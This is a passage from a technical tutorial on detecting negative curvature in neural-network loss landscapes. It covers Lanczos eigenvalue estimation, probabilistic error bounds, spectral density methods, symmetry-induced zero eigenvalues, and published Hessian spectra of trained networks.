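T describes H restricted to the combinations of v₁ to v_k, so the smallest Ritz value is the lowest Rayleigh quotient among all these combinations. Like any Rayleigh quotient, it rules out a minimum if it is negative. The residual takes almost no extra computation. If s is the unit eigenvector of T for a given Ritz value, the residual is β_k times the absolute value of the last entry of s.

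At the origin of the two-weight network, plain power iteration from (1, 0) went back and forth without finding an eigenvalue. Lanczos from the same start gives α₁ = 0, β₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, so the matrix T has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues, −1 and +1, are those of the Hessian.

Lanczos needs no shift. The vectors v₁ to v_k span the same space as v₁, Hv₁, H²v₁, …, H^{k−1}v₁, which is called the Krylov space. Tropp (2021), in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues*, points out that replacing H by H − cI leaves this space the same. The space therefore contains the vector that the shifted power method would reach for any c. Lanczos finds the lowest Rayleigh quotient in the whole space, so with the same start and number of products it is at least as accurate as the power method with the best shift.

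### How many products it saves

Every vector in the Krylov space has the form p(H)v₁, where p is a polynomial of degree below k. Its component along the i-th eigenvector is p(λᵢ) times that of v₁. The shifted power method always uses (x − c)^{k−1}. A Chebyshev polynomial is much better at separating λ_min from the other eigenvalues, because it stays between −1 and 1 on a chosen interval and grows very fast outside it. With the interval from 0 to λ_max, such a polynomial can lift an eigenvalue of −γ out of the rest after about

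k ≈ ½ √(λ_max/γ) · ln(2/a)

steps, where a is the overlap of the starting vector with its eigenvector. Lanczos does at least as well. The power method needed a number of steps proportional to λ_max/γ, without the square root. The table compares the two for a typical random start, under the previous section's assumption that the other eigenvalues that matter are close to zero.

| γ as a fraction of λ_max | Power method, a million weights | Lanczos, a million weights | Lanczos, a billion weights |
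|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 12 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 38 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 7,000 | 120 | 175 |

In the earlier example with a million weights, the power method's estimate turned negative only at step 526. The Hessian in that example has three distinct eigenvalues (10, 0.01 and −0.1), and in exact arithmetic Lanczos finds all of them after three Hessian-vector products. In a real network, the bulk of the eigenvalues is spread out, so about 40 products are more realistic. These take the same time as computing 80 to 160 gradients over the full training set, which is less than many training runs take.

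### Rounding errors, false duplicates and memory

Rounding errors prevent the Lanczos vectors from staying perpendicular. Each new vector has a tiny component along the older ones, and once a Ritz value has converged, the recurrence amplifies the component along the corresponding eigenvector. In neural networks this usually happens first for λ_max, which lies far from the bulk of the spectrum. After more steps, T has a second eigenvalue almost equal to λ_max, though H has only one.

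These false duplicates, or ghosts, are copies of real eigenvalues, so they do not by themselves suggest negative curvature where there is none. But they waste steps, and they can make the number of negative Ritz values higher than the number of negative eigenvalues. The count can also be too low, because in exact arithmetic all Ritz values from one starting vector are distinct, so an eigenvalue that H has twice appears only once.

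The standard remedy is to store every vector and, at each step, subtract from the new vector its components along all the earlier ones. Tropp's version does this subtraction twice, because one pass leaves rounding errors behind. Over 100 steps, the subtractions take about 40,000 operations per weight, compared with about 300,000 for one gradient over 50,000 examples in a fully connected network. The main obstacle is memory, since 100 vectors in single precision take up 0.4 gigabytes for a million weights and 400 gigabytes for a billion.

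There are several ways to use less memory:

- Restart the method. *Finding the Largest Eigenvalues of Large Matrices* describes the implicitly restarted version, which stops after a fixed number of steps, shrinks the stored set to its most useful combinations and then lets it grow again.
- Store only the latest vectors and accept the duplicates. This is usually good enough to find the smallest Ritz value. To get its eigenvector as well, one can repeat the run from the same start and add up the required combination along the way, provided that the products come out the same both times.
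- Analyse one layer at a time. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, did this with Lanczos for small trainable add-ons to language models, although they wanted only the largest eigenvalue.

If one layer's block of the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so does the full Hessian, because a direction that changes only that layer is still a direction in the full space. But the full Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue even when no block does. For example, at the origin of the two-weight network, the curvature is zero for each weight separately but −1 along (1, 1).

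With any variant, it is worth assembling and normalising the Ritz vector y at the end and computing Hy once more. The Rayleigh quotient and residual computed from this product are reliable even if the recurrence went wrong, because their accuracy depends only on the error in Hy.

### Bounds that do not depend on the gaps

In *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue by the Power and Lanczos Algorithms with a Random Start* (1992), Kuczyński and Woźniakowski bounded the error for a random start without assuming a gap between eigenvalues. For a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the expected relative error of the largest eigenvalue after k steps is of order ln(n)/k for the power method and (ln(n)/k)² for Lanczos. With a million weights and 1,000 steps, these are about 0.014 and 0.0002, ignoring constant factors.

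To use the bounds for λ_min, one applies them to λ_max·I − H. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its largest is λ_max − λ_min. The relative error is then

(estimate − λ_min) / (λ_max − λ_min).

The error is thus a fraction of the width of the spectrum, not of λ_min. O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979) showed in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix* that the power method's Rayleigh quotient is often a good approximation after very few steps. But such an approximation may still give the wrong sign for λ_min. If λ_max = 10 and λ_min = −0.1, an error of 1% of the width is 0.101, and the estimate could be +0.001.

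For Lanczos there is also a bound on the probability of a bad start. As van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst (1999) restate it in *Computing Probabilistic Bounds for Extreme Eigenvalues of Symmetric Matrices*, the relative error exceeds f with a probability of at most

1.648 √n · e^(−(2k−1)√f).

Tropp's bound for a single starting vector has the same form, with a constant of 4 instead of 1.648. The next table uses the smaller constant and gives the number of steps that are enough for Lanczos to return a value of zero or less, with a probability of at least 99%, if λ_min is as negative as stated.

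| −λ_min as a fraction of λ_max − λ_min | Steps for a million weights | Steps for a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61 | 78 |
| 0.001 | 191 | 246 |
| 0.0001 | 602 | 774 |

These numbers hold for every symmetric matrix, so they are often pessimistic. Van Dorsselaer and colleagues tested a matrix whose eigenvalues were the integers from 1 to 1,000. In theory, an error of at most 0.1% in the largest eigenvalue required 136 steps, but 48 were enough.

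For neural networks, λ_min is usually harder to estimate than λ_max. Tropp's bounds are better when few eigenvalues lie near the one being estimated, relative to the width of the spectrum. In the example with a million weights, the bulk at 0.01 is 99% of the width away from λ_max but only 1% away from λ_min, so nearly a million eigenvalues lie close to λ_min and almost none lie close to λ_max. Quick convergence of λ_max therefore doesn't show that λ_min has converged.

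No similar bound exists for the eigenvector. Del Corso proved in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start* that for any number of steps, there are matrices on which the power method's vector is still almost perpendicular to the true eigenvector. In the worst case, all the other eigenvalues are equal and extremely close to the one sought. The lack of a bound matters little for the check, which does not need the exact eigenvector.

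### A lower bound on λ_min from the run itself

The Ritz values show how low the curvature goes at least. Van Dorsselaer and colleagues also derive a limit on how much lower λ_min could be. Each Lanczos vector is a polynomial in H applied to the start, v_{k+1} = p_k(H)v₁, and the numbers α and β determine p_k. If a is the component of v₁ along the eigenvector of λ_min, then the component of v_{k+1} is a·p_k(λ_min). Since v_{k+1} has length 1, this component cannot exceed 1 in size, and so

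|p_k(λ_min)| ≤ 1/|a|.

Below the smallest Ritz value, p_k grows very steeply. For a random start and large n, |a| is at least about 0.0125/√n with 99% probability. So, with the same probability, λ_min is no lower than the point below the smallest Ritz value where |p_k| reaches 80√n. Finding this point takes very little computation compared with a Hessian-vector product.

A positive lower bound on λ_min would be strong evidence that curvature is positive in every direction. A network with many eigenvalues at or near zero will not give a positive bound, but the bound can still support a statement such as "λ_min is at least −0.002, with 99% confidence", which is the kind needed for the approximate second-order condition. The confidence level accounts only for the random choice of starting vector, because the derivation ignores errors in the Hessian-vector products.

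An unlucky starting vector can make the Lanczos estimate settle for a time on the wrong eigenvalue. Parlett, Simon and Stringer (1982) discuss this "misconvergence" in *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm*. Van Dorsselaer and colleagues show a case with a matrix of 1,024 rows whose two highest distinct eigenvalues are −19.7 and −49.2. The starting vector had less than a fiftieth of the typical overlap with the top eigenvector. The largest Ritz value stayed within 0.15 of −49.2 from step 37 to step 49 and only later moved toward −19.7. The residual rose from 5.65 at step 42 to 102 at step 55, much as it does for the power method when the estimate leaves a plateau. When the starting vector's overlap was even smaller, below the assumed minimum, some of the bounds were wrong.

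Using several random starting vectors at once makes failure less likely. For the same number of steps, Tropp's bound on the failure probability drops from 1% with one vector to about 0.007% with two, though the average error may hardly improve. On many processors, multiplying a matrix by several vectors takes about as long as multiplying it by one, but the memory needed to store them grows in proportion to their number.

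### Estimating the density of all eigenvalues

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same run to estimate what share of the eigenvalues lies in each range. A random unit start vector has a squared component along each eigenvector that averages 1/n, so every eigenvalue gets the same weight on average. After k Lanczos steps, each Ritz value gets a weight equal to the squared first entry of the matching unit eigenvector of T, and these weights add up to 1. For any polynomial f of degree up to 2k − 1, the weighted sum of f over the Ritz values equals v₁ᵀf(H)v₁ exactly. One averages the result over several random starts and usually replaces each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth plot.

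This works well for large groups of eigenvalues but poorly for a single one. In a network with a million weights, one negative eigenvalue has an average weight of 0.000001, which is too small to see on a linear scale. If the runs are too short, no Ritz value separates from the bulk to represent that eigenvalue, and averaging more short runs doesn't help.

Smoothing can also make negative curvature appear in the plot when there is none. If all eigenvalues equal 0.01 and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, 42% of the plotted density lies below zero. The smallest Ritz value and its residual are therefore better evidence of negative curvature than the plotted density.

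Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the method in *WinQ* to find out why training slows down when a language model's weights are rounded to between one and four bits. On a model with about a billion weights, they found positive and negative eigenvalues in comparable proportions and concluded that training gets stuck near saddle points. The density is good evidence that a large share of the eigenvalues are negative, and therefore that training had not reached a minimum. It is weaker evidence that a saddle point was nearby, because the gradient norm was still 0.1% to 1% of the weight norm.

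They counted estimates between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero, which made 41% of the estimates zero with three bits and 63% with one. But the largest eigenvalues also shrank, from about 6 to less than 1, so the same cutoff covers a larger part of the spectrum with one bit, which may explain some of the increase.

### A proof for networks with a few hundred weights

A full eigenvalue decomposition will find any negative curvature, which all the methods so far can miss. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) uses one to prove that such minima exist. The networks add up the outputs of 6 to 20 ReLU units, the target comes from a network of the same kind, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The expected loss then has an exact formula, so there is no sampling error. Averaging over the inputs also smooths out the kinks except at special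 points, such as where a unit's weights are all zero.

They ran gradient descent until the gradient for each unit had a norm of at most 10⁻⁹, and then had a computer establish three numbers:

- an upper bound ε on the gradient norm;
- a positive lower bound μ on λ_min;
- an upper bound B on the third derivative of the loss along any line, within a chosen distance of the point.

If ε is at most 9μ²/(25B), a local minimum lies within

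r = (3μ − √(9μ² − 25Bε)) / (2B),

provided that r is smaller than the chosen distance. The reasoning is the same as for the threshold μ²/(3ρ) in the first section.

Bounding λ_min was the hardest part. Standard software decomposes the Hessian into UDUᵀ, with the approximate eigenvalues on the diagonal of D, but rounding makes the result slightly wrong. Safran and Shamir used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to bound the error from storing the Hessian in ordinary numbers, the difference between the stored matrix and UDUᵀ, and the effect of U not being exactly orthogonal. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue is off by more than the sum of these bounds. Subtracting that sum from the smallest entry of D gives a proven lower bound on λ_min.

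With six units (36 weights), three of 1,000 runs ended near a minimum that was not global. The bound on λ_min there was 0.004699, and the exact minimum was at most 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ away. Its loss was at least 0.02508, compared with zero at the global minimum. With 20 units (400 weights), 94% of runs ended near non-global minima. Each check took between less than a minute and a few hours. At most 2.4% of the runs for any network size produced candidates that failed the check.

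The proof is limited by network size, and it also needs a strictly positive λ_min. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) studied the same kind of network in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. When the trained network has exactly as many units as the target, λ_min is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, at every global minimum. With even one extra unit, the global minima form continuous sets, so λ_min is zero there and the proof is impossible. Every global minimum where the loss is smooth also has points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to it. Weights with a small gradient and a slightly negative λ_min may therefore be right next to a global minimum.

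### Software and the choice of method

Without the rigorous error bounds, a full decomposition is practical for networks with up to some tens of thousands of weights. It also shows how many eigenvalues are close to zero. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) compares all the Hessian eigenvalues of a tiny network with the values its theory predicts. They agree to within 0.2%, and the eigenvalues show the two extra flat directions that the theory predicts. If only the sign of λ_min matters, a Cholesky factorisation is faster. It writes a matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, and apart from rounding errors, it succeeds with positive diagonal entries exactly when all eigenvalues are positive.

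For larger networks, the eigsh function in the Python library SciPy runs the implicitly restarted Lanczos method and needs only a routine that returns Hv. Its settings are easy to get wrong. The option "SA" selects the algebraically smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, while "SM" selects the one closest to zero, which in a neural network is almost always part of the bulk. By default, eigsh keeps only about 20 vectors between restarts and uses a tolerance of machine precision, which it may never reach if the products are inexact. Keeping more vectors and loosening the tolerance help. SciPy also runs on the CPU, so each vector has to be copied to the GPU and back. CuPy has a similar function that avoids this.

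PyHessian, a library for PyTorch, finds leading eigenvalues by power iteration without a shift, so it normally returns λ_max and other large positive eigenvalues. The library's density function runs Lanczos and also returns the Ritz values, the smallest of which estimates λ_min. The newer library curvlinops presents the Hessian of a PyTorch model in a form that eigsh accepts directly. For JAX, matfree provides Lanczos and density estimation.

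| Situation | Suitable method | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred weights and an exact formula for the loss | Full decomposition with rigorous error bounds | A proof that a minimum is nearby, if λ_min is positive |
| Up to tens of thousands of weights | Full decomposition or Cholesky factorisation | The sign of λ_min, unless it is within rounding error of zero |
| Enough memory for 50 to 200 vectors | Lanczos with all vectors stored | A direction of negative curvature, or a probabilistic lower bound on λ_min |
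| Enough memory for only a few vectors | Lanczos without stored vectors, or the shifted power method | A direction of negative curvature; a positive result is weaker evidence |
| The share of negative eigenvalues is of interest | Stochastic Lanczos quadrature | Large groups of eigenvalues, but not the absence of a single negative one |

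## Reading a smallest eigenvalue close to zero

Even an accurate measurement of λ_min on a trained network is usually zero or slightly negative, for two main reasons. Networks have symmetries, which are ways to change the weights without changing the loss, and many networks have more weights than training examples. Both produce directions with almost no curvature, where a small remaining gradient or error can make the curvature negative.

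### Directions in which the loss never changes

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. One can do this by adding the same amount to all the outgoing weights of a unit in the last hidden layer, or to all the output biases. If v is the direction of such a change, then L(θ + tv) = L(θ) for every θ and t. The gradient is then the same at θ + tv as at θ, so Hv, its rate of change along v, is zero.

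With h units in the last hidden layer, the Hessian of the plain loss therefore has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues at every setting of the weights. Since λ_min cannot exceed the curvature in any direction, it is never positive for such a classifier. A positive estimate means the iteration stopped too early or the code has a bug. The plain loss also has no strict local minimum.

Weights that have no effect on the network's outputs for the training data add more zero eigenvalues. Examples are the weights from an image pixel that is blank in every training image, and all the weights of a ReLU unit whose input is negative for every training example.

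### Rescaling a ReLU unit

For any positive number s, max(0, sz) = s·max(0, z). Multiplying the incoming weights w of a ReLU unit (bias included) by e^s and its outgoing weights a by e^(−s) therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and

L(e^s w, e^(−s) a) = L(w, a) for every s.

The derivative of the left-hand side at s = 0 must be zero, which gives

w·∇_wL − a·∇_aL = 0.

The second derivative must be zero as well. Let u = (w, −a), with zeros for all other weights. Because the path through weight space is curved, the second derivative contains two gradient terms besides the curvature along u:

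uᵀHu + w·∇_wL + a·∇_aL = 0.

By the first identity the two gradient terms are equal, so

uᵀHu = −2w·∇_wL.

Dividing by ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² gives the curvature along the unit vector. This curvature is negative if a gradient step would shorten w and positive if the step would lengthen it.

The two-weight toy network has the same symmetry, so the formula applies to it and reproduces the values of λ_min in the second section's table. At w = a = √0.9, the right-hand side is 0.18 for target 1 and −0.18 for target 0.8. Dividing by 1.8 gives 0.1 and −0.1.

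The first identity holds at every setting of the weights, so one can also differentiate it with respect to each weight. The result is

Hu = (−∇_wL, ∇_aL).

At a stationary point the right-hand side is zero, so u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Every ReLU unit with nonzero incoming weights contributes one such eigenvector, and these are linearly independent. A fully connected network with 1,000 such units has at least 1,000 zero eigenvalues at any stationary point of its plain loss.

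### Weights whose scale does not matter

Now let w be the weights just before a normalisation layer, so that L(sw) = L(w) for every positive s. Differentiating at s = 1 gives w·∇_wL = 0. Differentiating this identity with respect to each weight gives

Hw = −∇_wL, and therefore wᵀHw = −w·∇_wL = 0,

where w and ∇_wL have zeros in the places of all other weights. The curvature along w is always zero, but w is an eigenvector only if the gradient in these weights is zero.

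If that gradient is not zero, the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue. To see this, tilt w slightly toward g = ∇_wL. For a small positive t,

(w + tg)ᵀH(w + tg) = −2t‖g‖² + t²gᵀHg,

and the first term dominates, so the curvature is negative. The lowest curvature in the plane of w and g gives an upper bound on λ_min:

λ_min ≤ ½(κ − √(κ² + 4‖g‖²/‖w‖²)),

where κ is the curvature along g. For ‖g‖ = 0.4, ‖w‖ = 10 and κ = 1, the bound is −0.0016. The ResNet-101 that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet uses batch normalisation after nearly every layer, and its gradient never approached zero. In training mode, its Hessian almost certainly had a negative eigenvalue, and one can conclude this without computing any.

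The size of such an eigenvalue depends on the length of the weight vector. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, point out that multiplying batch-normalised weights by a number divides their gradient by the same number. The Hessian in these weights is divided by the number's square. If this holds for every weight, making all the weights ten times larger turns an eigenvalue of −0.01 into −0.0001, although the network computes the same function. One can correct for this by multiplying λ_min by ‖w‖² before comparing such networks.

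### What weight decay changes

As the second section showed, a weight-decay penalty adds c to every eigenvalue, and the plain gradient is −cθ at a stationary point of the penalised loss. For a ReLU unit, ∇_wL = −cw and ∇_aL = −ca, so the first identity for such a unit implies that w and a have the same length. The formula for Hu gives Hu = cu, and the penalty adds another c, so u is still an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is 2c instead of zero.

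In the second section's table, a decay of 0.1 gave a λ_min of 0.2, as predicted. With a more typical c of 0.0005, λ_min is 0.001. In a softmax classifier, the directions that shift all the scores equally have a penalised curvature of exactly c, so weight decay can make λ_min positive but no larger than 0.0005.

For weights before a normalisation layer, the curvature along w rises from zero to c. Whether a negative eigenvalue remains depends on the gradient. In the example above, the bound rises from −0.0016 to −0.0011, so λ_min is still negative. If κ were 10 instead of 1, the bound would rise from −0.00016 to +0.00034 and would no longer guarantee a negative eigenvalue. The penalised loss still has no stationary point in these weights, for the reason given in the second section.

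### More weights than examples

Symmetries explain only some of the near-zero eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues explain most of the others by splitting the Hessian into two parts. For a network with one output f and a loss ℓ(f) on each of N examples,

H = (1/N) Σ ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + (1/N) Σ ℓ′ ∇²f.

The first sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Each of its N terms has curvature in only one direction, so with n weights the whole sum has zero curvature in at least n − N independent directions. For the usual losses, the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalue of H must come from the second sum, in which ℓ′ measures how far the output is from fitting the example.

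If all eigenvalues of the second sum lie between −e and e, λ_min cannot be below −e. If there are also more weights than examples, λ_min cannot be above e, because in some direction all the curvature comes from the second sum. As the network fits its data better, ℓ′ shrinks. If the second derivatives of the outputs stay bounded, e shrinks with it and λ_min approaches zero. With squared error and a perfect fit, λ_min is exactly zero, and the point is a global minimum.

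### Spectra at the end of training

Early measurements are consistent with this for networks that could fit their data. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed exact Hessians of small networks after full-batch gradient descent. They trained networks with 18 to 434 weights on two clusters of points in the plane until the gradient norm was about 0.0001. Two large eigenvalues were well separated from the rest, and larger networks only added eigenvalues at and around zero. Because the gradient was not exactly zero, they concluded that training had not strictly converged to a critical point. Some small negative eigenvalues also remained.

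In 2017, Sagun and colleagues extended this to networks with about 5,000 or more weights. They trained four networks with 10 to 70 units per hidden layer on the same 1,000 MNIST digits. The large eigenvalues hardly changed with width. The share of negative eigenvalues stayed the same, so their number grew with the network. The negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones, and they persisted even though training had continued well after the loss stopped falling noticeably. Sagun and colleagues took them as a sign that the algorithm had not found a local minimum "yet", and thought that reaching one might take exponentially long.

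Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, studied a larger network, a LeNet image classifier with 3.3 million weights, also on MNIST. They used SciPy's eigsh function on a fixed subset of the training data. The largest positive eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than the most negative ones, and finding the 20 largest took much less computation than finding the three smallest. The directions of negative curvature also changed during training. Curvature along the eigenvector for the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 was positive at many other steps of the same run. An eigenvector from an earlier checkpoint therefore can't replace one computed at the final weights.

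Ghorbani and colleagues used stochastic Lanczos quadrature on full datasets to estimate the Hessian spectra of a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with over 11 million on ImageNet. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. For the rest of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

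The two datasets differed at the end of training. The table gives the energy of the negative and positive parts of the spectrum, computed by integrating the absolute value or the square of the eigenvalues over the estimated density.

| Network and measure | Negative part | Positive part |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, squares | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, squares | 0.025 | 0.036 |
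| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, absolute values | 0.434 | 0.449 |

Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the negative eigenvalues in earlier studies were tiny because the datasets were small enough for a network to fit perfectly. The split of the Hessian into two sums supports this explanation. A ResNet-18 cannot fit ImageNet perfectly, so ℓ′ stays large for many examples and the second sum can keep producing negative curvature. The negative part of the network's spectrum is too large to treat as a rounding error or a side effect of a symmetry.

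These studies are old, and their networks are tiny by current standards. More recent work on small networks can compare each eigenvalue with a prediction. Sareen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden units to reproduce the outputs of one with two. The third unit is redundant, so one hidden unit can be split into two copies that share its outgoing weights in any proportion without changing the function. This produces the two extra flat directions mentioned in the previous section. At zero loss, the sum of the eigenvalues and the product of the nonzero ones also matched the predictions to within 0.03%. In such a network, the eigenvalues near zero are truly zero, and the point is a global minimum.

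### Hovering above a valley of minima

Training with random batches does not usually stop on the floor of a valley of minima, but keeps moving slightly above it. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, show how this can produce small negative eigenvalues. They model the loss as

L = L* + ½ Σ λᵢ(φ) xᵢ²,

where L* is the loss on the floor, φ is the position along it, the xᵢ are displacements up the walls, and λᵢ(φ) is the steepness of the i-th wall. On the floor, the curvature along φ is zero. Above it, the curvature is ½ Σ xᵢ² λᵢ″(φ), which is negative near a place where the walls are steepest. Both this curvature and the excess loss L − L* are proportional to the squares of the displacements, so they should shrink together.

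To test this, Wei and Schwab trained a network with 6,220 weights on 500 MNIST digits for 10,000 epochs of full-batch gradient descent. They then continued training with batches of 5 to 250 examples and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1, so that the runs settled at different losses. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly proportional to the training loss.

Their model leaves out the bending of the valley floor, which can have a larger effect. In the toy network with target 1, the point w = a = √1.1 has a loss of 0.005 and is only 0.07 from the curve of minima that forms the valley floor, but λ_min there is −0.1. At w = a = √0.9, the loss is the same but λ_min is +0.1. The size of λ_min here is proportional to the distance from the floor, and so to the square root of the excess loss.

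A negative λ_min can occur because the network is slightly above a valley of minima. One can test this by lowering the loss with full-batch gradient descent and measuring λ_min again. The result is consistent with a valley if λ_min approaches zero along with the excess loss, but not if it levels off at a negative value.

### Stepping along the eigenvector

The eigenvalue describes the loss only very close to the weights. The guaranteed decrease from the first section, 2γ³/(3ρ²) for λ_min = −γ, is less than a billionth for γ = 0.001 and ρ = 1. The actual decrease can be much larger, and measuring it takes only a few evaluations of the loss:

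1. Take the unit vector v that the search returned, and its Rayleigh quotient λ.
2. For a series of distances t, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, compute L(θ + tv) and L(θ − tv) with the same data and settings as before.
3. Average the two changes from L(θ). This cancels the effect of the gradient, which is equal and opposite on the two sides.
4. Compare the average with the predicted change, ½λt², and record the lowest loss on the line and where it occurs.

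The toy network at w = a = √1.1 gives a typical result. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue −0.1 points along (1, −1), and moving a distance t along it in either direction changes the loss by exactly −0.05t² + t⁴/8.

| Distance t | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| 0.3 | −0.0045 | −0.0035 |
| 0.45 | −0.0101 | −0.0050 |
| 1 | −0.0500 | +0.0750 |

The agreement at short distances confirms the eigenvalue. The loss falls from 0.005 to almost zero at t = 0.45, where the line crosses the curve of minima. It then rises, and beyond about t = 0.63 it is higher than at the start, so the predicted change in loss has the wrong sign.

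If the average change is negative at small distances, the weights are not at a local minimum, though the possible decrease may be tiny. With λ = −0.001, a dip that ends at t = 0.1 can't be deeper than about 0.000005, provided the real change is no larger in size than the predicted one. If the loss stays constant over long distances, the direction is probably a symmetry. If it rises on both sides at every distance tested, the eigenvalue may be wrong, the dip may be too narrow to matter, or ReLU kinks may add upward curvature that automatic differentiation leaves out. Very short distances can't be used to test small eigenvalues because rounding hides the change. With a loss of about 2 in single precision and λ = −0.001, this happens for t below about 0.02.

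Alain and colleagues made this comparison on their LeNet. Along the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue, the quadratic prediction was acceptable over the whole range tested. Along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, it was reasonable only for |α| below about 0.05. Here α is a step size that is multiplied by the gradient's component along the eigenvector to give the distance moved, so 0.05 is not a limit on t. The plots are from step 50, very early in training, although Alain and colleagues say the behaviour was similar throughout the run.

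They also searched each line for its lowest loss. The best α was close to 1/λ for positive eigenvalues, as for a quadratic function, but seemed unrelated to λ for negative ones. The largest decreases along a single direction were in directions of negative curvature, and they did not shrink as training went on. The size of a negative eigenvalue is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss can fall, so one has to measure the decrease.

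### When the eigenvalue is exactly zero

If the curvature along v is exactly zero at a stationary point, the higher derivatives of the loss decide whether the point is a minimum. Along the straight line, the change in loss is

T₃t³/6 + T₄t⁴/24 + …,

where T₃ and T₄ are the third and fourth derivatives along v. If T₃ is not zero, the loss falls in one of the two senses, so the point is not a minimum. The three-weight loss of the first section is a case of this.

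If T₃ is zero, a positive T₄ is not enough for a minimum, because the loss may fall along a curved path. Suppose that all the other eigenvalues λᵢ are positive, and let bᵢ be the third derivative taken twice along v and once along the i-th other eigenvector. On the best curved path, the loss changes by qt⁴ to leading order, with

q = T₄/24 − ⅛ Σ bᵢ²/λᵢ.

A positive q means that the point is a strict minimum, and a negative q means that it is not a minimum. For the first section's example x₂² − x₁²x₂, T₄ is 0, b is −2 and the other eigenvalue is 2, so q = −¼, which matches the descent along the parabola. For the toy network at (1, 1), T₄ is 3, b is −√2 and the other eigenvalue is again 2, so q = 0. This is also correct, because the curved path is the curve of minima, but the fourth-order terms alone can't show whether the path is exactly flat.

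With one zero eigenvalue, q is a single number. With m zero eigenvalues, it becomes a polynomial of degree four in m variables, and the question is whether this polynomial is negative anywhere. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, show that such questions are NP-hard. Their example is

h(u) = Σ Dᵢⱼ uᵢ² uⱼ²,

where D is a symmetric matrix of whole numbers. At the origin, the gradient and the Hessian of h are both zero. Since h(su) = s⁴h(u), any negative value of h also leads to negative values arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when h is never negative. Substituting xᵢ = uᵢ² turns this into the question of whether xᵀDx can be negative when no xᵢ is negative.

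The eigenvalues of D do not always show whether the origin is a minimum. The matrices with rows (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −2), (−2, 1) both have the eigenvalues 3 and −1. The first gives u₁⁴ + 4u₁²u₂² + u₂⁴, which has a minimum at the origin. The second gives u₁⁴ − 4u₁²u₂² + u₂⁴, which is negative wherever u₁ = u₂ ≠ 0. Murty and Kabadi show that, with many variables, D can encode the subset sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. An efficient test for local minima would therefore solve that problem too.

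Ahmadi and Zhang note that this proof gives only a weaker form of hardness, because subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, but that one can strengthen the proof. They add that even if checking a given point is hard, an algorithm might still find particular minima that are easy to verify.

Some networks are simple enough to avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units, one output and squared error. In these networks, a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no "escape neurons". An escape neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, and some small turn of its incoming weights would make its output correlate with the remaining errors. Making that turn while also changing the outgoing weight lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the distance moved. These networks therefore can't have saddles at which the loss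 falls only at third order, like the saddle of the three-weight loss.

### Minimum or degenerate saddle?

Researchers disagree about what to call the end point of training when most eigenvalues are near zero and some are slightly negative. In *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017) argue that deep networks converge to degenerate saddle points, and that these are good enough in practice. They trained a network with 25 hidden units and 19,885 weights on MNIST and computed all the eigenvalues of its Hessian. When they trained with momentum, the network reached 96% accuracy, and on average 15,877 eigenvalues were positive, 2,383 negative and 1,620 zero. A noisy version of SGD designed to escape saddles ended with 2,713 negative eigenvalues.

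These counts are good evidence that the runs had not reached a minimum, provided that most of the negative eigenvalues were larger in magnitude than the rounding error. The paper does not report their sizes. The counts are weak evidence for a saddle point, where the gradient must be zero, because the paper does not report the gradient norm either, and training stopped once the error changed by less than 0.001 between epochs, which can happen while the gradient is still nonzero.

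The number of zero eigenvalues may also have a trivial cause. With most optimisers and starting weights it was close to 1,625, which is 25 times 65. If 65 pixels at the edges of the images are always blank, their weights to the 25 hidden units account for all of these zeros. The softmax symmetry should add another 26, but the count doesn't seem to include them. This suggests that rounding made them slightly positive or negative, and it may have done the same to other eigenvalues.

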